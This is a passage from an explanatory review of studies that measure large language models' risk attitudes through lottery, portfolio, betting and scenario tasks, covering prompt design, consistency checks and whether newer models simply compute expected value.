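A researcher can avoid many of these errors by adapting Eckel and Grossman's task, starting with the payoffs. Multiplying the originals by 3.5 gives 98/98, 84/126, 70/154, 56/182, 42/210 and 7/245, where each pair is the low and high payoff at equal odds. A model is less likely to recognise these numbers, and under constant relative risk aversion the cut-offs for r stay the same, so the results remain comparable with human ones.

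A model could still learn the pattern that the fifth gamble is usually best. To guard against this, a second set gives every gamble an expected value of 126: 126/126, 105/147, 84/168, 63/189, 42/210 and 7/245. Someone who considers only expected value has no reason to prefer any of them, while a risk-averse chooser still takes 126/126.

Next, the researcher presents the gambles in pairs, with the order and labels shuffled. Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, found that both order and labels bias the answers of GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Telling the models that the order and labels were random did not help. *GYROval* (2026) notes that GPT-4 chose the same slot up to 91.67 percent of the time in their experiments, and concludes that rearranging the options is the only workable remedy when researchers can reach a model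 only through a hosted service. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses both orders equally often and draws the label letters at random. Six gambles make 15 pairs, and showing each pair in both orders, with both ways of assigning the letters, takes 60 prompts.

Pairs also avoid a problem with longer menus. Buchanan and Foster found that adding a clearly worse third option can change how strongly a model prefers one of the original two. A researcher who wants a direct comparison with people can run the six-gamble menu separately. Wang and colleagues generally recommend open-ended answers over a fixed list of options, because the list changed the models' answers in 55 percent of their comparisons. They make an exception for tasks that need a list, as this one does.

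The prompt should say who receives the money and how much that person already has. One version might give the payoff to a user who has $5,000 in savings and has not stated an attitude to risk. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes a similar set-up, in which a chatbot chose on behalf of a human user. Other versions can ask what most people would choose, or which gamble has the higher expected value. If the model's answers to "Which do you prefer?" always match its answers to one of these versions, the researcher has no evidence that the model has a separate risk attitude of its own.

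Naming a beneficiary is different from assigning a persona, which changes who the model is supposed to be. Wang and colleagues advise against personas unless the research requires them, because personas changed the models' decisions in 36 percent of their comparisons.

Each question should start a new conversation, so earlier answers don't influence later ones. Wang and colleagues recommend a continuing conversation when one simulated participant answers several questions, but the aim here is to measure the probability of a single choice. Putting many questions into one prompt is worse. Doing so cut the small Qwen model's consistency on risk tasks from 0.98 to 0.74, on a scale where 1 means that some utility function explains every choice.

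For an open-weight model, the researcher can read the probabilities of the two labels directly. For other models, and for any model that writes out its reasoning first, the researcher needs repeated draws, because a single answer can't distinguish a 51 percent chance of choosing an option from a 99 percent chance. With 100 draws, an estimate near 50 percent has a standard error of 5 percentage points.

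Without a separate noise term in the analysis, an indecisive model may look cautious or bold. Buchanan and Foster's formula provides one by estimating how strongly choices respond to expected payoff and to risk. Suppose the model chooses between a gamble that pays 56 or 182 with equal probability and a riskier one that pays 42 or 210. The riskier gamble adds 7 to the expected payoff and 4,802 to the average squared payoff. The model is equally likely to choose either gamble when the risk-aversion coefficient β is 7/4,802, or about 0.0015, however noisy its answers are.

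Researchers should also report invalid answers, which only four of the twelve studies in Wang and colleagues' review did. Suppose a model refuses 10 percent of the time and takes the safer gamble in 60 percent of its valid answers. Had it always answered, it could have taken the safer gamble anywhere from 54 to 64 percent of the time, depending on its choices in the cases it refused. A difference in refusal rates between versions of the prompt can therefore look like a change in risk attitude.

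Using several wordings guards against a result that depends on one phrase. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) found that prompts with apparently identical instructions can produce noticeably different choices, often for no obvious reason. With four wordings, the 60 prompts become 240, and 20 draws of each give 4,800 answers per beneficiary. The researcher should estimate the risk attitude separately for each wording before averaging, because an average can hide opposite risk attitudes under two wordings. Wang and colleagues suggest worked examples and comprehension questions for complex tasks. These should not contain a sample answer that the model could copy, as the St. Petersburg prompt may have done.

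Finally, the researcher records the temperature and any top-p or top-k limits. Wang and colleagues recommend each provider's default temperature, but in their tests this was 1 for GPT-4o and 0.3 for DeepSeek-V3, so the models' noise levels were not directly comparable. They also recommend fixing the random seed, the number that determines the sequence of random draws. Each repeated draw needs a different seed, because reusing one could produce the same answer 20 times and hide the noise in the model's choices. Recording the seeds keeps the test repeatable.

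## Do models show a stable risk attitude across questions and domains?

A careful lottery test estimates a model's risk attitude in one kind of question. That attitude is a general feature of the model only if it holds when the wording, answer format and subject change. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* therefore gives separate scores for a model's average distance from risk neutrality and for how much its attitude shifts between domains. A third score describes whether the model switches between the lottery and a sure amount gradually or abruptly around its certainty equivalent.

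The strongest evidence for stable risk attitudes comes from two July 2026 studies. Buchanan and Foster found that all twelve of their models were risk averse when choosing between portfolios. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, found that five of six models ranked in the same order, from most to least cautious, in three very different tasks. But Hartley, Hamill and colleagues (2025), in *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour*, found that most models were risk neutral, including the same version of GPT-4o that Buchanan and Foster classed as risk averse.

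### Six checks on portfolio choices

Buchanan and Foster asked each model to choose between two annual portfolios and reply with only "A" or "B". Every portfolio had an expected return between 2 and 18 percent and a standard deviation, which measures how widely returns vary, between 10 and 55 percent. Seven models were open-weight and five were private models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and none reasoned before answering.

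A single risk-aversion coefficient describes a chooser well only if its choices are consistent, so Buchanan and Foster also ran six checks, each scored from 0 to 1.

| Check | What a model must do to pass | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Put all its probability on the labels offered | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Reflexivity | Give two identical portfolios equal probability | 0.00 | 0.84 |
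| Monotonicity | Favour a portfolio with a higher return and less risk | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Transitivity | Favour X over Z if it favours X over Y and Y over Z | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Continuity | Pass through indifference as a worse portfolio gradually turns into a better one | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keep the same odds between two portfolios when a clearly worse third one joins them | 0.12 | 0.92 |

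The models did very well on the checks on returns and risks. Transitivity matters because someone who prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X would pay a little for each swap and end up with the original portfolio but less money. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest transitivity score, and every other model scored above 0.95.

Perfect scores on monotonicity and continuity are limited evidence of a stable risk attitude. A risk-neutral chooser also takes the portfolio with the higher return and lower risk, so passing the monotonicity test reveals little about risk attitude. The continuity check includes only cases in which the model ranks the starting portfolio below a reference portfolio and the final one above it. Its ranking must therefore switch somewhere in between, unless it switches right at one end.

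Models did much worse when the change should have made no difference. When both options were the same portfolio, Gemma 4 31B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always picked the same label. Even Llama 3.1 8B, which had the best reflexivity score, split its probability about 58 to 42 rather than evenly.

Adding a clearly worse third portfolio also changed how strongly models preferred one of the original two. Gemma 4's score of 0.12 corresponds to a 15-fold change in the odds, and Llama 3.1 8B's score of 0.92 to a change of about 18 percent. These scores overstate Llama's relative stability because its logits respond only about one-fortieth as much to a difference in value as Gemma's do. Dividing each change by the model's responsiveness κ gives a shift equivalent to roughly 1.8 percentage points of expected return for Gemma and 4.2 for Llama, so Llama was less stable by this measure despite having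 the best score.

These changes in strength of preference reverse a choice only if the two portfolios are close in value. Buchanan and Foster's results therefore support a stable ranking of portfolios that clearly differ in value, but not a stable strength of preference.

The stable ranking holds for answers averaged over different orders of the options, whereas a user normally sees an answer to one order. Buchanan and Foster averaged in this way for all their checks except completeness and reflexivity. Their appendix shows that position also affects choices between different portfolios, although their main text treats the bias as harmless on the grounds that it appears only between identical ones. They counted how often the seven open-weight models picked the same position after the two portfolios had swapped places. This never happened when one portfolio was better on both return and risk.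 It happened in 14 percent of cases when the portfolio with the higher return was also riskier, and in 42 percent when the two were about equally good. Only the last two kinds of question reveal a risk attitude.

### How risk averse the twelve models were

The risk-aversion coefficient β in Buchanan and Foster's formula ranged from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. Suppose a portfolio has an expected return of 10 percent and a standard deviation of 10 percent. Qwen would choose a portfolio with a standard deviation of 20 percent instead only if its expected return were at least about 11 percent, and Ministral only if it were almost 15 percent. A risk-neutral chooser would accept any return above 10 percent.

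Rewording the question changed some of these estimates considerably. Buchanan and Foster gave the open-weight models the same portfolios in a more compact layout and in sentences with different verbs. They also asked four of the models to explain their reasoning before choosing.

| Model | Original wording | Compact layout | Different verbs | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 | 0.0039 |
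| Qwen 3 14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 | not tested |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 | not tested |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 | 0.0097 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 | 0.0050 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 | 0.0065 |

Every estimate in the table is positive, so rewording the prompt did not change the direction of any model's risk attitude. The degree of risk aversion was stable in only some models. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 8B hardly changed, while Llama 3.1 8B went from the second most risk averse of the seven to practically risk neutral. Ministral's coefficient fell by more than half under both new wordings, so part of the nearly fourfold gap between the most and least risk-averse models comes from the wording of the original prompt.

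Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral also respond least to expected return. Since β is the response to risk divided by the response to return, a small change in a weak response to return can change β a lot. The standard errors don't capture this because they measure uncertainty within a single wording.

Written reasoning did not make the four models risk neutral, and it increased the effect of an option's position in the list. Without reasoning, listing an option first affected Llama 3.1 8B's choices as much as adding about 4.5 percentage points to the option's expected return. With reasoning, the equivalent was about 14 points.

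The formula describes some choices better than others. For the open-weight models, it explained 89 to 98 percent of the variation in logit gaps on portfolio pairs that Buchanan and Foster had selected to make the estimates precise, but only 48 to 71 percent on randomly selected pairs. The coefficients stayed close to their original values, however, so they depend less on which portfolios are selected than on the wording.

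### Training a known attitude into a model

No one knows a model's true risk attitude in advance, so Buchanan and Foster checked whether the method measures attitudes correctly by training one into a model and then trying to measure it. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B towards a β of 0.0001, which is nearly risk neutral, and another towards 0.0045.

For each pair of training portfolios, the researchers used the target β to calculate how far apart the logits of "A" and "B" should be. Training then adjusted the model's weights to bring the actual gap closer to that number. It also penalised the model for favouring a position or changing its odds when a worse option appeared.

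On portfolios that were not in the copies' training data, the estimates were 0.000087 and 0.00456. Both targets fall just outside the 95 percent confidence intervals implied by the reported standard errors, although Buchanan and Foster write that they lie within them. The misses are too small to matter in practice. The formula also explained more than 99 percent of the variation in each copy's logit gaps.

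The trained copies were much more coherent than the original. Their reflexivity scores were about 0.99, up from 0.84. The score for ignoring a worse third option rose to 0.95 in the nearly risk-neutral copy and fell to 0.80 in the risk-averse one. But both copies responded far more strongly to value, so the shift caused by the third option, converted into expected return as before, fell from about 4.2 percentage points to 0.1 and 0.6 respectively.

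This is good evidence that the method can recover a risk attitude when a model has one. It also shows that a language model can have a nearly constant attitude within one format, which makes the instability of the untrained models harder to dismiss as measurement error. But Buchanan and Foster tested the copies on new portfolios in the format used for training. A model that has learned to apply one formula to returns and standard deviations may behave quite differently when offered a bet on a coin flip.

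### Drones, patients and investments

Sun and colleagues tested whether a risk attitude carries over to other domains. They gave three tasks to 100 people and six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Qwen3 Max.

In the drone task, the player steers a drone across a grid with walls while a hidden wind pushes it sideways. A player who uses more moves to correct course and fewer to fly towards the goal counts as more cautious. In the triage task, the player watches a simulated patient's vital signs and assigns one of five urgency levels, and a more urgent level counts as more cautious. In the investment task, the player studies the recent prices of three assets and divides money among them, and a larger share in the most volatile asset counts as bolder.

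A model could act cautiously in these tasks because it avoids risk or because it judges the danger to be greater than other models do. To separate these explanations, Sun and colleagues also asked each model to rate the danger from 0 to 100. If two models both rate a patient's danger at 60, but one assigns urgency level 2 and the other assigns the less urgent level 3, the second is bolder. If the first model had rated the danger at 80, its higher rating alone could explain the difference.

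They sorted the decisions in each task into five categories, from most cautious (1) to boldest (5), and fitted a curve that predicts the average category at each danger rating. The risk attitude score is

∫₀¹ E(x) dx,

where x is the danger rating divided by 100 and E(x) is the predicted category. The score is therefore the model's average decision if every danger rating were equally common. The slope of the curve is a separate measure, which shows how strongly decisions respond to perceived danger.

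Most models were stable when Sun and colleagues repeated the same situation 30 times. When its danger ratings were similar, Sonnet 4.5 made its most common decision 99.7 percent of the time, averaged over the tasks. Grok 4 was the least consistent, with an average of 80 percent and 66 percent in triage. Qwen3 Max's decisions were consistent, but its danger ratings for the same drone situation varied by about half their average.

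The next table ranks the models from most cautious (1) to boldest (6).

| Rank | Drone | Triage | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Grok 4 | Grok 4 |
| 2 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| 3 | Gemini 3 Pro | DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
| 4 | Qwen3 Max | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
| 5 | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3 Max | Qwen3 Max |
| 6 | Grok 4 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 |

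The models rank in the same order of risk-taking in the triage and investment tasks, but the rank correlation between the drone task and either of the others is only 0.33. Grok 4 was the most risk-taking model in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. Without it, the order is identical in all three tasks.

Five of the six models rank in the same order in all three tasks, and this agreement is very unlikely to be luck, even though it depends on leaving out Grok 4. If all the rankings were random, five given models would have the same order in three tasks about once in 14,400 times, and the chance that any five of the six would do so is at most about 1 in 2,400. Grok 4 is harder to explain. Its risk attitude may differ between domains, or its inconsistent decisions may have made its scores unreliable. In either case, a user could not have predicted its behaviour in one task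 from its rank in another.

The agreement among the other five models might also come from differences in how they rate danger, rather than in risk attitude. Suppose one model rates the same danger 10 points higher than another, but both always make the same decisions. At any given rating, the first model is facing a milder situation, so its decision looks bolder. Its higher ratings would have this effect in all three tasks, so the two models would rank in the same order each time even though they act identically. Ruling this out would require comparing the models' decisions in identical situations as well as at identical ratings.

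In the drone task, the danger rating is an even weaker control because the model gives it after the flight. A model that chose a careful route and hit nothing may then rate the environment as safe. The decision can therefore influence the rating that Sun and colleagues use to explain it.

Even if the ranking reflects risk attitude, it does not show how far any model is from risk neutrality. None of the three tasks states the payoffs and their probabilities, so there is no expected value to compare a decision with. All six models could also become more cautious in medical decisions without changing rank. People do seem to shift in this way. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* cites an experiment in seven European countries in which participants were more risk averse in health scenarios than in equivalent scenarios about bombs. The order of the models by the slope of their curves also differed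 across tasks. At most, the order of the five models from most to least cautious carries over from one task to another.

Sun and colleagues also found that the models' scores fell in a narrow band near the middle of the human range. They suggest that training on human feedback averages many people's attitudes into one, but they tested no models from before that training. Some of the narrowness is expected, because six models will usually span a smaller range than 100 people. The human scores may also be noisier. Each model completed 100 trials per task, while people had at most 15 minutes and so may have made fewer decisions, which would spread their scores out more than their underlying attitudes.

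### Models that price gambles at their expected value

Hartley and colleagues directly asked six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for certainty equivalents, the smallest amount of money the model would accept instead of a gamble. For gambles with a negative expected value, they asked for the most negative amount. The prompt told the models to think step by step and give a reason before the amount. Each model answered 15 times at a temperature of 1.

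On 56 classic gambles from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, GPT-4o's median answer was exactly the expected value in 54. It valued a 50 percent chance of $100 at $50, while the median in the original human experiment was $36. For a 5 percent chance of $100, GPT-4o answered $5 and people answered $14. The human answers were published in 1992 and are probably in the training data, but GPT-4o didn't repeat them.

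For the main analysis, Hartley and colleagues used 56 other gambles, most of which combined a gain with a loss. They fitted a formula from prospect theory, which treats gains and losses separately and allows for people misjudging probabilities. Every parameter equals 1 for a chooser who always gives the expected value.

| | Curvature for gains | Curvature for losses | Loss aversion | Weighting of probabilities (gains) | Weighting of probabilities (losses) |
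|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.88 | 0.88 | 2.25 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.94 | 1.05 | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.19 | 0.93 | 0.86 |

The estimates for the two smallest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were less precise. For instance, GPT-4o mini's loss aversion could plausibly be between 0.47 and 1.33.

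Hartley and colleagues also found that this apparent stability depends on how the model answers. They repeated an earlier method with GPT-4o on the classic gambles. It gives the model a list of sure amounts to accept or reject, then a second list to narrow down the point where acceptance begins. Both methods gave stable answers for gambles with gains, but the list method gave erratic answers for gambles with losses, which Hartley and colleagues attribute partly to misunderstanding of the question. Their results therefore support stability across many gambles within one answer format.

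### How one model can look both cautious and neutral

Hartley's team used the same August 2024 version of GPT-4o as Buchanan and Foster, so a change in the model cannot explain their disagreement. In the portfolio task, GPT-4o's β was about 0.007, and the model would accept an increase in standard deviation from 10 to 20 percent only if the expected return rose from 10 to roughly 12.5 percent.

The choice of formula cannot explain the disagreement either. Answers that equal the expected value 54 times out of 56 would show little risk aversion under any reasonable formula. In the portfolio task, GPT-4o responded to risk as well as return, whereas a risk-neutral model would simply favour the higher return. The formula does affect how large the risk attitude appears and whether numbers from two studies are comparable. Prospect theory can explain a cautious answer by loss aversion or misjudged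 probabilities, whereas Buchanan and Foster's formula can explain it only through β.

The answer format is a more plausible cause. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* notes that people tend to look more risk averse when they choose between two gambles than when they put a price on each. The difference may be greater for models, because a model that writes out its reasoning can calculate the expected value and report it as the price, while a model that has to answer with one token can't work it out in writing first. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* found that asking for an explanation shifted models' choices between gambles, and so did replacing stated odds with a history of past outcomes. Models without reasoning training were more sensitive to context.

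Written reasoning is probably not the whole explanation, since the four models that reasoned about portfolios stayed risk averse. The tasks also differ. When a gamble's payoffs and probabilities are stated, the obvious calculation is its expected value, which is a natural answer to a question about price. The portfolio prompt already gives the expected returns, along with a standard deviation that shows one option is riskier, so the model only has to decide how much the extra risk matters. Financial writing usually treats that risk as a drawback. No one has yet tested this directly by having GPT-4o price the portfolios and choose between the gambles.

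Another possibility is that GPT-4o has the same preference in both tasks and only the stakes differ. For an investor with all their wealth in the portfolio, β is approximately r/200, where r is the coefficient of constant relative risk aversion. (The 200 comes from measuring returns in percent and from the ½ in the standard approximation of utility.) GPT-4o's β then corresponds to an r of about 1.4, and the twelve models range from about 0.6 to 2.3. Someone with an r of 1.4 and $100,000 in savings would value a 50 percent chance of $100 at about $49.98. This person would look risk neutral in Hartley's task if their answers were rounded to the nearest dollar, but clearly risk averse in the portfolio task.

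A betting game makes this explanation less likely. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* showed models ten boxes in two colours. One box hid a coin, and the models bet part of their points on its colour. They almost always chose the more common colour. If a win adds as many points as a loss removes, a risk-neutral player who chooses that colour bets as much as the rules allow. The reasoning models o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet around 90 percent of their points at all odds, which fits risk neutrality as well as risk seeking, the study's label for them.

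The same version of GPT-4o generally bet less than half its points. The version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that priced every kind of gamble at its expected value in Hartley and colleagues' study typically bet less than 30 percent and was the most risk averse of the five models. A player who treats the points as their entire wealth could reasonably bet that cautiously, but with an r of 1.4, they would raise the bet from about 14 percent when six of the ten boxes share a colour to about 66 percent when nine do. GPT-4o's bets changed much less with the odds than people's did, so a single value of r does not describe its choices even within this one game.

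## Are newer models expressing an attitude or calculating expected value?

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose answers are hard to reconcile, both date from 2024. Mikaelson and colleagues, at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, tested their successors for a benchmark published in November 2026. Most were close to risk neutral, and rewording the question hardly changed their answers. The researchers suspect both results occur because the models calculate the expected value of each option and pick the higher one. If so, a stable answer to a lottery question may be no better evidence of a preference than a stable answer to a multiplication problem.

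### A ladder of sure amounts

The basic question offers a choice between a sure amount of tokens (points in a game, not pieces of text) and a gamble that pays 20 tokens or nothing with equal probability. The sure amount takes eleven values, from 5 to 15 tokens, and each model answers 50 times at each value. A logistic curve fitted to the answers gives the certainty equivalent.

The gamble's expected value is 10 tokens, but the researchers count a certainty equivalent of 9.5 as neutral because the two options are equally good when the sure amount is 10. A model that maximises expected value gambles when the sure amount is 9 and takes the sure amount when it is 11. If it always takes the sure 10, its answers switch between 9 and 10, and the fitted curve crosses 50 percent at 9.5. If it always gambled at 10, its certainty equivalent would be 10.5.

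A result of 9.5 therefore doesn't establish exact risk neutrality. Anyone whose true certainty equivalent lies between 9 and 10 gives the same answers. Under constant relative risk aversion, this includes every r from 0 to about 0.13.

The certainty equivalent for OpenAI's full-size models rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 (an r of about 0.29) to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The smaller models changed less steadily. GPT-4.1 mini was at 10.02, which the researchers call risk seeking even though it is almost exactly the gamble's expected value, while the later GPT-5.4 nano was still at 7.06. All sizes of GPT-5.6 were within half a token of 9.5.

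### Which models give stable answers

Mikaelson and colleagues then gave four current models many versions of the same question. One set of 37 changed the wording or layout but not the gamble. Some were in legal prose or the style of a detective novel, and one replaced "50%" with "5 in 10 times". A second set of 31 mostly added one sentence, for example that it is a Tuesday or that the user's poker group will see the answer.

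The table gives the results in tokens. The first column is the standard deviation of the certainty equivalent when the question stays the same, and the other columns give the largest difference between versions. For the two sets of prompts, the researchers left out the 20% of versions that varied most.

| Model | Same question | Answer format | Order of options | Amounts shown together or separately | New wording | Added sentence |
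|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.312 | 0.431 | 0.950 | 1.459 | 0.860 | 0.907 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.030 | 0.185 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.034 | 0.022 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.001 |

Higher figures mean more variation, so Claude Opus 5 is by far the least stable of the four. The researchers call it "substantially more stable" than the others, but this must be a slip, because they state in a caption that lower values mean more stable behaviour.

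The zeros probably make the other three models look steadier than they are. The sure amounts are a whole token apart, so a model that switches sharply between 9 and 10 scores 9.5 whether its true certainty equivalent is 9.1 or 9.9. Some of Opus 5's variation may also be reasonable. A few of the added sentences say that the tokens are useless, or that a charity will receive money in proportion to them, and either could be a good reason to choose differently.

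### One rule as the source of stability

Calculating expected value gives the same result however someone phrases the question, whereas a judgement about how much risk is acceptable may vary each time. If newer models rely on the calculation more often, they should become more stable and more risk-neutral at the same time, as the OpenAI models did.

Some of the evidence comes from the answer format. Older OpenAI models were closer to risk neutral when they explained their thinking before answering, and when all eleven sure amounts appeared in one prompt. Mikaelson and colleagues argue that both formats make it easier to work out the expected value and compare it with the sure amount. The result for explanations supports this better than the result for the full list, because the list runs from 5 to 15 and a model that simply switched choices in the middle would also look risk neutral.

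Most of the leading models also switch completely from the gamble to the sure option between one amount and the next, while people usually switch gradually. Calculating expected value would produce this pattern, but so would a definite risk attitude with very little choice noise.

If maximising expected value were the only source of stability, models would become unstable whenever they departed from it. The researchers tested this with realistic scenarios in which models tended to be cautious. In three of them, the bad outcome was only a smaller quantity, such as less revenue or fewer trips. Changes to the prompt moved the certainty equivalent by 15 to 24 percent of the distance between the worst and best outcomes, equivalent to about 3 to 5 tokens on the 20-token gamble. In three matched scenarios, the bad outcome had a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge or the seizure of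 a bank. The models were just as far from expected value in these scenarios, but the same changes moved the certainty equivalent by only 1 to 6 percent of that distance.

The researchers therefore broadened their explanation. They suggest that answers are stable when one rule obviously applies, such as "maximise expected value" or "never cross the threshold", and that otherwise the model makes a new choice each time and small changes can change its answer. In a scenario about farming policy, most of the instability came from adding an instruction to maximise the quantity at stake.

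This is plausible, but six scenarios is a small sample, and almost any stable behaviour can be described afterwards as following a rule. The threshold results also have a more ordinary explanation. If a bridge closes, the number in the prompt doesn't measure the whole loss, so a chooser who maximises expected utility would also stay on the safe side however the question is worded.

### What the models wrote before choosing

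The researchers also examined explanations from an older and a newer model in each of seven families. They collected 13,538 answers in which a model had chosen the option with the lower expected value. Two models from other developers classified the explanations without being told which model had written them.

Older models had usually calculated expected value even when they chose the option with the lower one. In 11 of the 14 models, at least 93 percent of such answers stated an expected value. Miscalculation explained at most 5 percent of them outside the GLM family, where it reached 11 percent. The models mostly identified the option that was better on average, then chose the other because of something in the scenario. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2 all did this more often than their successors.

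Among answers that followed expected value, the share that never engaged with the scenario also rose from older to newer models in all seven families. The largest rise was from 35 percent for GPT-4o to 93 percent for GPT-5.6.

Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that models did not become more consistent by learning to compute expected value. This conclusion fits the GPT family least well. GPT-4o stated an expected value in 54 percent of all its answers and GPT-5.6 in 94 percent, so the GPT models may have become more consistent partly by calculating more often.

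The researchers also acknowledge that a model's explanation may not reveal what caused its choice. The two models used to classify the answers did not agree on whether an answer that discussed the scenario had deliberately disregarded it. It is therefore unclear how often newer models consider the circumstances and then disregard them.

The choices themselves changed in the same direction. The researchers measured how each model treated bare gambles, then checked whether adding a scenario changed its choices. Out of up to 21 scenarios per model, 10 clearly shifted GPT-4o's choices, 13 shifted Gemini 2.5 Pro's, 11 shifted Claude Sonnet 4's and 5 shifted DeepSeek V3's, while at most one shifted each successor's. The trend is not universal, since GLM-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick are both more cautious about bare gambles than the models they replaced.

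### Caution that grows with the stakes

The clearest evidence that the models don't always maximise expected value comes from a test with larger sums. Each gamble paid either half or one and a half times its expected value, with equal probability. The expected value ranged from $10 to $10 million, and the prompt stated it so the models didn't have to calculate it. The table shows the approximate share of the expected value that each model would give up for certainty.

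| Model | At $10 | At $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |

So Sonnet 5 would accept about $7.6 million instead of an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the models may be reproducing human caution about large sums, or that training has made them more careful when more is at stake.

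The models may also assume that the money goes to someone with ordinary savings. A person with $1 million and an r of 1 would be almost risk-neutral on the $10 gamble but would give up about 12 percent of the $10 million one. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers roughly fit this pattern. The other three models give up 5 to 10 percent even on the $10 gamble, which savings cannot explain.

Two smaller models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, looked most like expected-value maximisers, staying within 4 percent of expected value at every scale. They may simply have used the expected value given in the stakes prompt, since neither behaved this way with the bare gambles used as a baseline. Llama valued an even chance of $400 or nothing at about $123, well below its expected value of $200. When a gamble's low payoff was zero, Qwen took every sure amount on offer, however small.

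### Choosing for itself, a person or another AI

The researchers returned to the 20-token gamble and told nine models to choose for themselves, for a person or for another AI system. In the last two cases, the model had to estimate what the recipient would prefer. The table gives the certainty equivalents for six of the nine.

| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
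| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

The first five models were most cautious when answering for a person. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3 8B made no reliable distinction. The caution is easy to explain as a prediction of what the person would want, since most people are risk averse. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers are more surprising because it gave the expected-value answer even when the prompt asked what a person would want.

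Next, the researchers attached consequences to the tokens. For an AI recipient, more tokens meant more processors or stronger steering towards helpful and aligned behaviour. For a person, each token was worth $10. Of 42 usable comparisons with the plain version, 20 showed a statistically significant change, and 18 of those were towards caution. Opus 5's certainty equivalent for its own tokens fell by 0.51 when they meant more processors and by 1.06 when they meant stronger steering. Gemini 3.8 Flash responded only to money for a person, with a fall of 0.67, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not respond to any of the consequences.

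These shifts are hard to read as a dislike of risk. The prompts gave no exchange rate for processors or steering, so a model could be taking the sure amount because it treats the first few units as more useful than later ones. That explanation works less well for money, because the most a person could win was $200. As in earlier tests with hypothetical rewards, no recipient got anything.

### Pensions, autonomy and refusals

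Even the most risk-neutral models became cautious in one realistic scenario, where they managed a pension fund for teachers. They chose between a fund with a guaranteed annual return and one that would return either 12 or 2 percent a year for a decade, with equal probability. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro departed from their baseline only in this scenario. Buchanan and Foster's twelve models were also risk averse about portfolios, so investment questions may bring out caution that plain gambles do not.

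The expected value is less obvious in this scenario than in the others. The risky fund's average return is 7 percent a year, but a dollar in it grows to either $3.11 or $1.22 over ten years. Those outcomes average $2.16, and a safe fund would need to return 8 percent a year to match that. Eighty-two explanations, mostly from newer models, used compound growth or another measure suited to the subject, and 74 of them concerned the pension fund.

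Opus 5 did plenty of calculation in two replies to the same offer of a certain 5 percent, but made opposite choices depending on what it calculated. In one reply, it took the safe fund because an r of about 5 seemed right for a pension. In the other, it took the risky fund because it calculated that even an r of 10 made that fund worth 5.9 percent a year, but it had applied r to a single year's return. Over the full decade, an r of 10 makes the risky fund worth less than 3 percent a year, and the safe fund is better for anyone with an r above about 2.8.

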